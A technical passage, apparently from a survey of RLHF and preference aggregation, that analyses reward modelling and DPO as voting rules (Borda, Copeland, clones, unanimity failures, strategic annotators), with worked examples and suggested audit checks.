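The rewards for A and B differ by only 0.09. How much this matters depends on the penalty for departing from the reference model. If the reference model gives all three responses equally often and training reaches its optimum, the probability of each response is proportional to e^(r/β). With β = 0.1, the calculation is:

| Response | Reward | Reward ÷ 0.1 | e to that power | Share of the total |
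|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.060 | 0.60 | 1.82 | 28.4% |
| B | 0.149 | 1.49 | 4.46 | 69.7% |
| C | −0.209 | −2.09 | 0.12 | 1.9% |

With β = 1, the trained model would give A 35% of the time, B 38% and C 27%. With β = 0.01, it would give B 99.99% of the time. The votes and the order are the same in all three cases.

The same proof applies to DPO, whose loss has β × log(p(y)/q(y)) in place of the reward, where p is the model in training and q is the reference model. The same rewards minimise both losses, so on the 45-voter profile with β = 0.1, DPO ends up with the same 28%, 70% and 2%. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with enough data, the ratio p(y)/q(y) under DPO ranks responses in the order of their Borda scores.

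The theorem concerns this ratio, not how often the trained model gives each response. Suppose the reference model gives A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each. After training with β = 0.1, the trained model gives A 54% of the time and B 44%. B's share has more than doubled and A's has fallen, as their Borda scores require, but A is still the most common response.

Shirali and colleagues also point out that DPO's original derivation goes wrong when annotators disagree, because it assumes that everyone shares one reward function. If different groups have different rewards, the population's choices generally don't follow a single Bradley–Terry model, even if each group's choices do. DPO still produces a policy, but the rewards that policy implies are not the average of the groups' rewards.

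Switching to another training method may not change the voting rule. Identity preference optimization (IPO), an alternative to DPO, replaces the logistic loss with a squared error, but Shirali and colleagues note that it too follows the Borda score. Holliday and colleagues show that, for complete rankings, the logarithm of p(y)/q(y) rises in proportion to y's Borda score under one version of IPO, whereas the relationship is curved under DPO. However, a different loss can also change the rule. In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) treat the loss function as the part of RLHF that determines how votes are combined, and argue that most existing methods rely on a single principle, usually the Bradley–Terry model. On this view, changing the loss to make training more stable may also change whose preferences prevail.

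### Hidden context

So far the conflict has come from 45 people with different rankings. But the proof uses only the shares P(y over z), and it doesn't matter how those shares arise. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects annotators' judgments but isn't part of the reward model's input. They describe four sources:

- **Different annotators.** The data set combines the judgments of many people, and the reward model doesn't know who made which one.
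- **Different objectives.** Some annotators judge helpfulness and others judge harmlessness, and the developer merges the results.
- **Missing information.** Annotators may respond to something the reward model can't see, such as the date.
- **Noise.** The same person may judge the same pair differently on different occasions.

All four enter the same average. The 45-voter profile could come from three groups of people, or from a single annotator who applies one criterion 40% of the time, another 36% and a third 24%. The pairwise shares and the rewards would be the same in both cases.

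The source of the disagreement still matters to the developer. If it is only noise, the developer wants to average it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when the noise is independent, has the same distribution for every response, and isn't too unusual in form, the learned order matches the order of average utility, where utility is how much a person values a response. Problems arise when hidden context affects some responses more than others.

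One experiment tested this case with synthetic data. Each option is a number a between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, an option's utility is a. From 0.8 upwards, a hidden coin toss makes it either 2a or zero. The average utility is a in both ranges, so a method that followed average utility would rank options with larger a higher.

The Borda scores look very different from the average utilities. Under the paper's definitions, an option below 0.8 has a Borda score of a + 0.1, and an option above it has a/2 + 0.05. The score climbs to 0.9 as a approaches 0.8, drops to 0.45, and then rises only to 0.55. The option with the highest average utility, a = 1, therefore has the same Borda score as a = 0.45. In the paper, an ordinary reward model trained on such comparisons gave scores that closely followed the Borda scores and departed from average utility. This happens because an option worth 2 half the time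 and 0 the other half wins only about half its comparisons, and the data don't record the size of its wins.

This experiment checks that training finds the solution the theorem describes under near-ideal conditions, where the options lie on a single line and the source of conflict is known. It gives little evidence about how large language models behave on real responses.

In a second experiment, closer to practice, the researchers used HH-RLHF, an Anthropic data set in which annotators judged some pairs of responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They trained three reward models based on Llama 2 and tested them on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, prompts that try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each pair had one safe response and one harmful one.

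| Labels used in training | Prefers the harmful response | Agrees with people about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, mixed together | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The mixed reward model keeps most of the helpfulness but prefers the harmful response in a quarter of cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues attribute this to the Borda count, since harmful responses often score well on helpfulness. The result fits that explanation but doesn't show that the Borda count in particular is responsible, because almost any way of averaging the two objectives would probably give a figure between 3.7% and 52.4%.

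With the original labels, the reward model could infer the objective from the prompt, because annotators had mostly judged harmlessness on prompts written to provoke harmful answers. It scored responses to those prompts by harmlessness and responses to the others by helpfulness, so there was little conflict to average. To hide the objective, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. The results on this mixed data therefore show what happens when the objective is hidden, and probably overstate the problem in the original data.

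Some conflicts may have a simple remedy. If a developer knows which objective, instruction or group of annotators lies behind each comparison, adding this information to the reward model's input lets the model learn a separate set of scores for each case. Someone still has to decide which scores to use when training the language model, but the decision becomes visible. For cases where nobody has recorded the context, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model outputs a range of scores for each response.

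### Majority labels turn the Borda count into Copeland's rule

The theorem applies to whatever labels the reward model learns from, including the majority labels that many developers use. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) show that reward modelling with majority labels implements Copeland's rule.

Majority labelling replaces P(y over z) with 1 if most annotators prefer y and 0 if most prefer z. In the 45-voter profile, the 64% for A over B becomes 100%. The earlier proof doesn't depend on where the shares come from, so the reward model now ranks responses by the Borda scores computed from these new shares. Since each new share is 1 or 0, a response's Borda score is the fraction of its contests that it wins by a majority, and ranking by that fraction is Copeland's rule.

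This one step in preparing the data changes the ranking in all three of the examples used so far:

| Profile | Ranking from individual votes | Ranking from majority labels |
|---|---|---|
| 45 voters | B, A, C | A, B and C tie |
| Condorcet's 81 voters | B, A, C | A, B, C |
| Five voters and three colours | red, blue, green | blue, red, green |

Because of the tie in the 45-voter profile, the reward model gives all three responses the same reward. Training then leaves their relative probabilities as they were in the reference model. If the reference model gave each response a third of the time, the trained model would too. Training on the individual votes with β = 0.1 would instead make it give B 70% of the time.

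In the other two profiles, majority labels put the Condorcet winner first. Xiao and colleagues prove that this happens whenever a Condorcet winner exists, and they present majority labelling as a small change that removes a conflict between RLHF and voting theory. This is an advantage for a developer who thinks a majority should prevail, and majority labelling requires no change to the training code.

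Labelling each pair only with its majority winner makes close and lopsided contests indistinguishable. Among Condorcet's 81 voters, A's 41 to 40 win over B gets the same label as B's 69 to 12 win over C. Since these labels all agree with one order, the loss has no minimum, and the gaps between rewards keep growing until a penalty or the end of training stops them. A reward model trained this way can assign a very high probability to a preference that one voter could have reversed. Majority labelling is hard to justify even if all disagreement is noise. If annotators are trying to identify the better response and sometimes make mistakes, a narrow majority suggests that the two responses are close in quality, and the label discards that information.

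*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) summarises another result from Xiao and colleagues, that RLHF always favours the Condorcet winner if a single annotator labels each comparison. This guarantee is much weaker than it sounds, because the "majority" on each pair is then one person. If a voter drawn at random from the 45 labels each pair, A wins both of its contests 26% of the time, B does so 27% of the time and C 15%, and otherwise the labels form a cycle. The reward model follows the labels, but they are weak evidence of what most of the 45 people prefer. In practice, a reward model also learns from similar prompts that other annotators have judged, which probably brings back some of the averaging, and with it the Borda count.

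Pairwise comparisons don't contain enough information for a developer to apply some voting rules. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, among rules that award points by position, only the Borda count can be worked out from the pairwise shares alone. Suppose two voters rank three responses BAC and CAB. Every pair is tied at one vote each. Every pair is also tied if they rank the responses ABC and CBA instead. But under plurality voting, B and C share first place in the first case, and A and C share it in the second. To use plurality voting or instant runoff, a developer would have to collect rankings or ask people for their favourites.

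To judge how a team handled conflicting preferences, a reader needs to know how the team processed the labels before training, as well as which loss it used. Two teams could start with the same votes and run identical training code, yet one would in effect apply the Borda count by training on every vote, while the other would apply Copeland's rule by training on majority labels. Keeping every annotator's vote lets a team try both and compare the results, because the Borda ranking can't be recovered from the majority labels alone.

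## When the trained model departs from the Borda ranking

Reward training reproduces the Borda ranking only if the developer knows how the population splits on every pair of responses, every response faces the same mix of opponents, and the reward model can give each response any score. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly.

Collecting more comparisons for one pair than for the others can change the winner. In the 45-voter profile, the best-fitting rewards put B first and predict that 48% of people prefer A to B, when 64% actually do. If the developer collects twice as many comparisons between A and B as for each of the other pairs, with the same vote shares, errors on that pair count twice as much, so the fitted prediction for it moves closer to the actual vote. The rewards then predict 54% and put A first. The winner changes once the pair has about 23% more comparisons than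 each of the others. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* recounts a 2020 result by Noothigattu and colleagues, who used unequal counts to show that fitted rewards can contradict the majorities even when the majorities form a consistent order.

### When all responses share the same weights

A real reward model calculates every score from the same parameters instead of storing a separate score for each response. This lets it score responses that nobody has judged, but it also means that changing one score changes others. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest version, in which each response has a fixed list of numbers, called features, and its reward is a weighted sum of them. Training chooses the weights. The model assumes that each person also judges responses by a weighted sum of the features, with their own weights. Halpern and colleagues'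 survey compares this setup to building a reward model by replacing a language model's last layer and training only the new layer on comparisons.

Ge and colleagues examined whether such reward models satisfy unanimity, which is Arrow's Pareto condition applied to rewards. If everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred response should get the higher reward. The Borda count satisfies unanimity, and so does Bradley–Terry training with free scores. But Ge and colleagues proved that with shared weights, unanimity can fail under the Bradley–Terry loss and a broad class of other convex losses.

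*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives an example with one voter that shows how a trained model can depart from the Borda ranking. Suppose the features are detail and warmth, and the voter gives detail a weight of 0.5 and warmth a weight of 1. Response X has features (1, 0), Y has (0, 0) and Z has (−0.1, 0.1). The voter scores X at 0.5, Z at 0.05 and Y at 0, and so ranks them X, Z, Y.

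The squares of the trained weights must now add up to 1, which limits their size. The table compares the voter's own weights, scaled to that size, with the weights that minimise the Bradley–Terry loss under this limit.

| Voter's choice | Loss with weights (0.45, 0.89) | Loss with weights (1.00, 0.06) |
|---|---|---|
| X over Y | 0.494 | 0.314 |
| X over Z | 0.512 | 0.289 |
| Z over Y | 0.671 | 0.741 |
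| Total | 1.677 | 1.344 |

The trained weights give Z a reward of −0.09 and Y a reward of 0, even though the only voter prefers Z. Two of the three comparisons involve large differences, mainly in detail. Putting nearly all the weight on detail makes the model much more confident about those two but causes a small error on Z and Y, whose features barely differ.

Without the limit, training could avoid the mistake by making the voter's own weights ever larger, which would bring all three losses towards zero. But disagreement among voters has a similar effect to a limit. If some people prefer X to Y and others prefer Y to X, a large difference in reward produces a large loss on one group's comparisons, so training keeps the weights moderate.

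Ge and colleagues' proof uses this effect with two groups and six responses. In a version with specific numbers, 30 people give detail and warmth a weight of 1 each. Another 15 care only about brevity, so they give detail a weight of −1 and warmth a weight of 0. The six responses are K, L, M and a near-copy of each.

| Response | Detail | Warmth | Score from the 30 | Score from the 15 | Trained reward |
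|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.936 |
| K′ | 1.99 | 1 | 2.99 | −1.99 | 0.931 |
| L | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.480 |
| L′ | 0.99 | 1 | 1.99 | −0.99 | 0.475 |
| M | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| M′ | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.004 |

All 45 people prefer M′ to M, but the trained model ranks M higher. The groups split 30 to 15 on K against L, L against M and K against M, and the rewards that best fit these equal splits are evenly spaced. Detail alone produces even spacing, because K, L and M have 2, 1 and 0 units of it, so training gives detail a weight of 0.46 and warmth only 0.02. The result also contradicts majority rule, because a majority agrees with the 30 people's ranking on every pair.

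A reward difference of 0.004 hardly matters by itself, and training would rank M′ above M if the copies differed from the originals ten times as much. The weights cause larger errors on responses outside the training data. Suppose the model can also give a response with features (−1, 2). Both groups would score it 1 point above M, but its reward is 0.41 lower. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives both responses equally often, the trained model would give the new response about one-sixtieth as often as M, even though everyone prefers it.

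Training on majority labels doesn't solve this problem. Ge and colleagues show that it recovers the majority order whenever one exists and some set of weights can produce it. But they prove that, with shared weights, every rule that uses only the winner of each majority contest violates unanimity on some profile, because such a rule treats a 45 to 0 vote the same as a 23 to 22 vote.

### Do more flexible reward models help?

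Shared weights cause no conflict when there are few responses. Hollender and Kraiczy point out that, with two features and three responses that don't lie on one line, the weights can produce any differences in reward, so unanimity holds. With more features, more responses can have independent scores. With a large embedding, the list of features that a language model computes for a text, the weights can probably give a handful of responses to one prompt almost any scores. But the same weights have to score the responses to every prompt in the training data, which may contain millions of comparisons.

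Hollender and Kraiczy also prove that a more flexible formula doesn't guarantee unanimity. Unanimity can fail for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree. It can also fail for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, provided the parameters have a suitable upper limit. In both cases, two features and three voters are enough for unanimity to fail.

Hollender and Kraiczy's proofs place two responses very close together and arrange the others so that the best-fitting rewards slope the wrong way there. The construction needs more responses for more flexible models. It uses 8 for a polynomial of degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. For networks, it uses 27 at width 2 and about 1.5 million at width 100. Smaller counterexamples may exist, so these numbers don't show that wide networks are safe. The proofs show that failures are possible, but not that they are common in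 real data. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the result extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the networks used in current language models.

Unanimity is rare among dozens of annotators, but Hollender and Kraiczy note that the voters may instead be a few written principles. If a developer judges responses by helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, one response will often beat another on all three, and a reward model that scores the worse response higher is hard to defend.

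### Choosing comparisons that restore unanimity

In these examples, unanimity fails because some kinds of comparison dominate the loss. Hollender and Kraiczy ask whether better-balanced data would help. Subtracting one response's features from the other's gives each comparison a direction, such as "less detail, more warmth", and a length, which is larger when the responses differ more. They prove that unanimity holds for weighted-sum rewards if the comparisons cover all directions equally, all have the same length, and at least two voters have different directions. The guarantee covers every possible pair of responses, including those missing from the training data.

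The proof relies on symmetry:

1. With perfectly balanced data and weights of a given size, a voter's loss depends only on the angle between the trained weights and the voter's own. The smaller the angle, the lower the loss.
2. Suppose everyone prefers moving in some direction, but the trained weights penalise it.
3. Tilt the trained weights towards that direction without changing their size. With a suitable tilt, they move closer to every voter's weights.
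4. Every voter's loss falls, so the original weights didn't minimise the total.

A developer can make the lengths equal by rescaling the differences before calculating the loss, but the proof also requires balanced directions. In the one-voter example, rescaling leaves Y and Z nearly tied because two of the three comparisons still point in almost the same direction. Hollender and Kraiczy show with an example that balanced directions aren't enough either when the lengths vary.

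No developer can cover every direction in an embedding with thousands of features, so the theorem is more useful as a guide to collecting data than as a guarantee. Balanced data also doesn't make the reward model follow majorities, and Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it should. If 51% of voters share one set of weights and 49% share another, strict majority rule would decide every comparison as the first group prefers, and a shift of two percentage points would let the second group decide them all instead. A reward model that falls between the two groups may be preferable.

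Ge and colleagues propose replacing the loss with a voting rule called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. The rule counts how many majority contests each response wins, then fills the ranking from the top. At each position, it goes through the remaining responses from most wins to fewest and picks the first one for which some set of weights can produce the ranking so far, including that response, while respecting every unanimous preference. A computer can check each response quickly by solving a set of linear inequalities.

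This rule satisfies unanimity and follows the majority order whenever the weights can produce it. It also puts a majority's first choice on top, and moving the winner up in someone's ranking never makes that winner lose. In the example with K, L and M, it returns the 30 people's ranking, with M′ above M. It needs only reliable estimates of which option wins each contest and which pairs are unanimous, not complete rankings. But like Copeland's method, it ignores the size of majorities, so an arbitrary tie-break would decide the result in the 45-voter profile.

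### One annotator for each comparison

Developers often have only one label for each pair, not the population's vote shares. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* argues that this helps explain why RLHF works well in practice despite violating so many voting axioms.

The argument assumes that each response's score can be set freely and that every pair of responses has exactly one label, though different people may label different pairs. Training then works as it does with majority labels. It ranks a response first if that response beats every other, and if the labels form a complete order, it reproduces that order. Xiao and colleagues call this agreement with majority rule "largely incidental", since developers use one annotator per pair to save money. They warn that it can disappear when developers pay for several labels per pair and train on each one separately.

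But the winner among single labels may not be the population's choice. In Condorcet's example of 81 voters, A is the Condorcet winner and B is the Borda winner. If randomly chosen voters supply the labels, training puts each candidate first this often:

| Source of the three labels | A first | B first | C first | Three-way tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate random voter for each pair | 37% | 42% | 4% | 17% |
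| One random voter for all three pairs | 38% | 48% | 14% | 0% |

With one label per pair, training therefore picks the Borda winner more often than the Condorcet winner. The second row resembles the procedure of Ouyang and colleagues. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* notes that they asked each labeler to rank between four and nine responses. If one person ranks all the responses to a prompt, the labels can't conflict, and the reward model reproduces that person's ranking.

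A simpler explanation for RLHF's success is that annotators largely agree on many tasks, so the Borda count and majority rule usually pick the same response. If so, RLHF should do worst where values differ, however many labels each pair has. Using one annotator per pair to satisfy a voting axiom would be a mistake, because it hides disagreement without resolving it.

### How a supporter can make a response less likely

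The trained model depends on the reference model as well as on the votes, so Holliday and colleagues treat DPO as a voting rule with two inputs, the preference profile and the reference model's probabilities q. The rule gives each response y a probability proportional to q(y) × e^(r(y)/β), where r is the Bradley–Terry reward fitted with free scores.

Under a version of positive involvement for probabilities, adding a voter who ranks a response first shouldn't make the model less likely to produce that response. DPO can violate this for any value of β, even though its rewards follow the Borda order and the Borda count itself satisfies positive involvement.

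The proof starts with three voters, who rank the options ACB, CAB and CBA. A fourth voter then joins and ranks them ABC. The table shows e^r for each option, scaled so that B's value is 1.

| Voters | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACB, CAB, CBA | 3.14 | 1 | 9.88 |
| The same three and ABC | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The new voter ranks A first, yet A's lead over B shrinks from 3.14 to 3. This voter is also the first of the four to prefer B to C, which had been the strongest option. In a Bradley–Terry fit, a win over a strong opponent raises a score considerably, so the new ballot raises B's score by more than A's.

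Suppose the reference model gives A and B half the time each, and C so rarely that it remains rare after training. With β = 1, the fourth voter lowers A's probability from 75.9% to 75%. The drop can be much larger if β is small and the reference model strongly favours one response. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives B 74,000 times as often as A, A's probability falls from 56% to 44%.

Such lopsided reference models are normal when the options are complete responses. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its words, so small differences at each word multiply into enormous ones. In one case from the CoVal data, the reference model, Mistral Nemo, gives one of the four responses a probability of about 1 in 10^14. DPO's formula raises that probability to 87%, but adding one more participant who ranks the response first lowers it to 27%. In another case,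 adding a participant who ranks a response last raises its probability from 7% to more than 99%.

To see how common this is, Holliday and colleagues looked for CoVal profiles that are sensitive to one voter. In these profiles, removing someone who ranks a response first or last changes that response's probability by at least one percentage point. They then counted the sensitive profiles in which such a change goes the wrong way. At β = 0.1, the usual setting, the results for 1,320 profiles were:

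| Reference model | Sensitive profiles | Sensitive profiles with a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo | 158 | 22 (14%) |
| Qwen2.5 | 105 | 16 (15%) |
| Qwen3 | 107 | 21 (20%) |

Only 8% to 12% of profiles are sensitive, so failures occur in less than 2% of all profiles. Holliday and colleagues consider the higher failure rates among sensitive profiles more relevant, because it isn't reassuring if failures are rare only because single voters rarely matter. A developer can use the lower rate to estimate how often the problem would arise on prompts like these, and the higher rates to judge how far to trust the result when one person's ranking does make a difference. When the reference model gave all four responses equally often, the researchers found only negligible failures.

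Trained models behave the same way. Holliday and colleagues ran DPO separately on each profile for which the formula predicted a noticeable change in the model's probabilities, and 65 of the 67 predicted failures appeared. When they trained one model on 154 profiles together, its probabilities differed more from the formula's predictions, because training on one prompt also changed its probabilities on others.

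DPO does satisfy monotonicity, a related requirement that a response never become less likely when an existing voter moves it up and changes nothing else. The perverse effects arise when a voter joins or leaves, because adding or removing a ballot also changes the contests between the other responses.

### A loss that keeps the Borda scores

Holliday and colleagues offer an alternative called Borda-IPO. The developer first calculates every response's Borda score B(y), and then trains the model to minimise

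the sum over all pairs of (log(p(y)/q(y)) − log(p(z)/q(z)) − η(B(y) − B(z)))².

Here η sets how strongly the votes move the model. At the optimum, p(y) is proportional to q(y) × e^(ηB(y)). Adding a voter who ranks a response first now always raises that response's probability, unless it is already 0 or 1. In the three-voter example, A's lead over B grows from 2 points to 3 when the fourth voter joins.

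The drawback is that adding voters moves the model further even when their preferences are split in the same proportions. If 450 people voted in the same proportions as the 45-voter profile, B would lead A by 30 points instead of 3, and with the same η the model would move ten times as far on the logarithmic scale. A developer whose prompts have different numbers of annotators would need to decide whether those with more should count for more.

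Ordinary IPO avoids this by dividing by the number of voters, but then it can violate positive involvement. Suppose everyone so far ranks ACB, and a new voter ranks ABC. A's average lead over B falls below two places, so A can become less likely if the reference model almost never gives C. That seems easier to defend than DPO's failure, since the new voter puts A and B closer together than the others did. In the example with three voters, by contrast, A's average lead over B rises from 0.67 to 0.75 places, yet DPO makes A less likely.

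### Checks an auditor can run

An auditor who has the individual votes, the reward model and the reference model can test for most of these problems without retraining anything:

1. **Count comparisons and annotators for each pair.** If the counts are unequal, refit the rewards with equal weight on every pair and see whether the top response changes. If most pairs have one annotator, the data can't show what a majority prefers.
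2. **Look for reversed unanimous pairs.** Collect the pairs on which every annotator or every written principle agrees, and count how often the reward model ranks them the other way. Use pairs with enough judges, since five people choosing at random would all agree about 6% of the time.
3. **Compare the reward model with free scores.** For prompts with many comparisons, fit a separate Bradley–Terry score to each response. If the reward model gives a different order, its shared parameters or its training on other prompts have changed the result.
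4. **Examine the differences between features.** Hollender and Kraiczy suggest rescaling them to equal length and applying principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. If a few directions dominate, the developer can give more weight to comparisons in neglected directions or collect more of them.
5. **Remove one voter at a time.** For a model trained with DPO, recalculate the probabilities from the formula without each annotator in turn. Flag any response that becomes more likely when someone who ranked it first leaves, or less likely when someone who ranked it last leaves.
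6. **Compare the finished model with the reference model.** Divide each response's probability after training by its probability before. If the ratios follow the Borda order but the final probabilities don't, the reference model is the reason. If the ratios don't follow it either, the earlier checks can help to locate the cause.

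## How duplicates, sampling and strategic annotators move the result

These checks take the list of responses and the votes as given. But even if nobody's actual preferences change, the winner can change when a developer adds a paraphrase of a response or samples some responses more often than others, or when annotators misreport what they prefer.

### Adding a paraphrase

Suppose the developer adds A′, a paraphrase of response A, to the 45-voter profile, and every voter finds it slightly clumsier than A and ranks it immediately below.

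| Response | Borda score without A′ | Borda score with A′ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 47 | 92 |
| A′ | – | 47 |
| B | 50 | 66 |
| C | 38 | 65 |

Adding A′, a paraphrase of A, changes the winner from B to A. A gains 45 points for beating A′, while B gains only 16, because most people prefer A to B and therefore also prefer A′ to B. Even if people were evenly divided between A and A′, A would still win by 69.5 points to 66.

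Borda complained that similar candidates hurt each other under plurality voting by splitting their supporters. Under the Borda count, a slightly worse copy helps the original, and whoever writes the list of candidates can exploit this. If the developer adds two paraphrases of C, and everyone ranks them just below C, then C moves from last place to first, with 128 points to B's 118 and A's 83.

Voting theorists call such near-copies clones. Options are clones if no voter ranks any other option between them. In 1987 Nicolaus Tideman proposed that a rule should be independent of clones, meaning that adding a clone never changes the winner, except perhaps from one clone to another. Ranked pairs, Schulze's method and instant runoff meet this requirement, and all three choose A with or without A′.

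Clones are rare among political candidates but hard to avoid in generated text. As Halpern and colleagues explain, a model's responses to one prompt cluster around a few answers, each worded in many ways. Sampling and filtering affect how many wordings of each answer reach the annotators as much as people's preferences do. A developer can merge exact copies before training, but paraphrases are harder to catch.

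Duplicates can also raise a candidate's ranking by luck. In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) study public leaderboards that rank language models by people's votes. Even assuming that all voters share the same preferences and that the Bradley–Terry model is correct, a company can gain by submitting identical copies of one model, because each copy gets its own random sample of votes and only one has to score well. Similarly, if two answers are equally good and one of them appears in two wordings, the top-scoring response will express that answer about two-thirds of the time. Collecting more votes removes this advantage, but not the one in the table.

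### Weighting responses by how distinct they are

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) adapts Tideman's requirement to reward models. Under its definition, a training method is robust to approximate clones if, for any tolerance δ, there is a distance ε such that when a response is added within ε of an existing one, the two get rewards within δ of each other and no existing response's reward changes by more than δ. The definition assumes that the vote shares in the data match those in the population, so it does not account for sampling error.

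Under ordinary Bradley–Terry training, duplicating one option can change which option wins. The proof uses three groups, making up 40%, 30% and 30% of annotators, whose preferences form a cycle like the one in the 45-voter profile. Option a wins at first, but adding an exact copy of c makes b the winner. Annotators choose b over c 64% of the time and a over c only 45% of the time, so a second c gives b more extra wins than it gives a.

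Their remedy is to give each response a weight w(y), the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to y than to any other response on the list. Training then minimises

the sum over all ordered pairs of w(y) × w(z) × P(y over z) × log(1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z))),

plus a small penalty on large rewards. The rewards now rank responses by a weighted win rate, in which each opponent counts according to its weight.

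In an example from Procaccia and colleagues, every possible response is a point in a square with sides of length 1, and the list contains three of the corners, with weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. They add a fourth response 0.1 away from one of the corners weighted 0.375. That corner's weight falls to 0.025 and the new response gets 0.395, for a total of 0.42. The two weights are unequal, but their total is close to the original 0.375, and it would be even closer if the two responses were nearer each other.

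In the 45-voter profile, suppose A and A′ get a weight of 1/6 each, and B and C get 1/3 each. The win rates, counting a comparison with oneself as half a win, are:

| Response | No paraphrase | With A′, ordinary loss | With A′, weighted loss, everyone prefers A to A′ | With A′, weighted loss, people split evenly between A and A′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 51.5% | 63.6% | 59.8% | 51.5% |
| A′ | – | 38.6% | 43.1% | 51.5% |
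| B | 53.7% | 49.2% | 53.7% | 53.7% |
| C | 44.8% | 48.6% | 44.8% | 44.8% |

The weights restore B's win only if A and A′ divide the votes fairly evenly, with at most 28 of the 45 people preferring A. The robustness theorem assumes this kind of near-tie. It requires each annotator's reward to change gradually with distance, and choices to become close to coin tosses when rewards are close. If annotators reliably notice that the copy's wording is a little clumsier, adding the copy still helps the original.

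Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on a single prompt, "Describe Paris". GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, wrote descriptions that focused on food, art or romance, and simulated three types of annotator whose tastes formed a cycle. Each data set had 1,000 comparisons, and the second included descriptions focused on restaurants, which were near-clones of the food descriptions. Under the ordinary loss, adding them moved the highest average reward from romance to art. The Borda count would shift the same way, because 70% of the simulated annotators preferred art to food and only 40% preferred romance to food. Under the weighted loss, the rewards barely changed.

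This confirms the mechanism but shows little about how often it matters, since the researchers chose a population in which clones would make a difference. The theorem also needs many comparisons for every pair, but in real data a newly generated response may appear in only one comparison. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar responses first and treating each group as a single option.

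The weights also depend on how the developer measures similarity. An embedding might place "you should leave your job" close to "you should not leave your job", because the sentences share almost all their words. The method would then treat opposite answers as near-copies and reduce the weight of both. Someone also has to define the space of possible responses. Procaccia and colleagues used a cube with up to 1,500 dimensions, and acknowledge that many points in it may not represent a reasonable answer. A narrower space gave similar results in their experiment.

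*Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud, 2025) sets out general conditions for other possible weightings, including that similar items share their weight and that small changes in the items change the weights only slightly. These conditions still require a measure of distance. For contested questions, having people judge which responses give the same answer may be safer than relying on an embedding.

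### Changing the mix of opponents

A paraphrase matters partly because it changes what the other responses have to beat. In reward training, the developer can also change a response's win rate, and so its Borda score, by drawing some opponents more often. In the 45-voter profile, any of the three responses can win:

| Share of A, B and C in the comparisons | A's win rate | B's win rate | C's win rate | Winner |
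|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-third each | 51.5% | 53.7% | 44.8% | B |
| 25%, 50%, 25% | 54.7% | 52.8% | 39.7% | A |
| 70%, 15%, 15% | 50.7% | 43.7% | 53.2% | C |

Whether A or B leads depends only on C's share of the responses. Against C, B gets 16 more votes than A. Against either A or B, A gets 6.5 more votes than B, again counting a response against itself as a tie. A therefore leads when C's share is less than 6.5/22.5, or 28.9%. Adding A′ reduced that share from a third to a quarter, so A would have won even if people had been evenly divided between A and its paraphrase.

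The ranking can depend on how often each response is sampled, even with unlimited comparisons. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of user and three responses. Raising the third response's share of the sample from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. They also analysed a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated how strongly Republicans, Democrats and others favoured each answer, then calculated Borda scores. Moving 20% of the sampling probability between answers changed which one came first. The survey asked about people's own plans, not which answer is best, so it illustrates the sensitivity but doesn't show how common it is in training data.

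The problem can get worse when a developer trains in rounds and collects each new batch of comparisons on the latest model's responses. Suppose each round fits new rewards to the new batch alone, then trains with β = 0.1 from the same reference model, which gives A, B and C equally often. After the first round, the model gives B 70% of the time and C only 2%. Since C is now rare, A wins the second round, and the model gives A more than 99% of the time. Almost every opponent is now A, and most people prefer C to A, so C wins the third round and the model gives it 98% of the time. B then wins again. The model keeps cycling through the three responses even though the 45 people's preferences haven't changed. Pooling each batch with the earlier ones would dampen these swings.

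A developer can make the result less accidental by deciding in advance which responses to compare against. Sampling them from the current model measures whether a response improves on what users get now, while weighting each distinct answer equally measures how it compares with the range of available answers. The votes can't determine which comparison to use, so anyone reporting a Borda-based result should say how the responses were sampled.

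### Reporting a false ranking

So far everyone has answered honestly. But the 18 people who rank the responses ABC don't get their favourite under the Borda count, and some of them can make A win by pretending to prefer C to B. Each person who reports ACB takes a point from B and gives it to C.

| Number who report ACB | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47 | 50 | 38 | B |
| 4 | 47 | 46 | 42 | A |
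| 10 | 47 | 40 | 48 | C |

A wins with 4 to 8 false reports, but with 10 or more the group gets C, its worst option. The manipulators therefore have to coordinate, or at least guess how many others will report falsely. The other voters can also respond. After 4 false reports have made A the winner, 6 of the 16 voters who rank BCA can report CBA and elect C, which they prefer to A.

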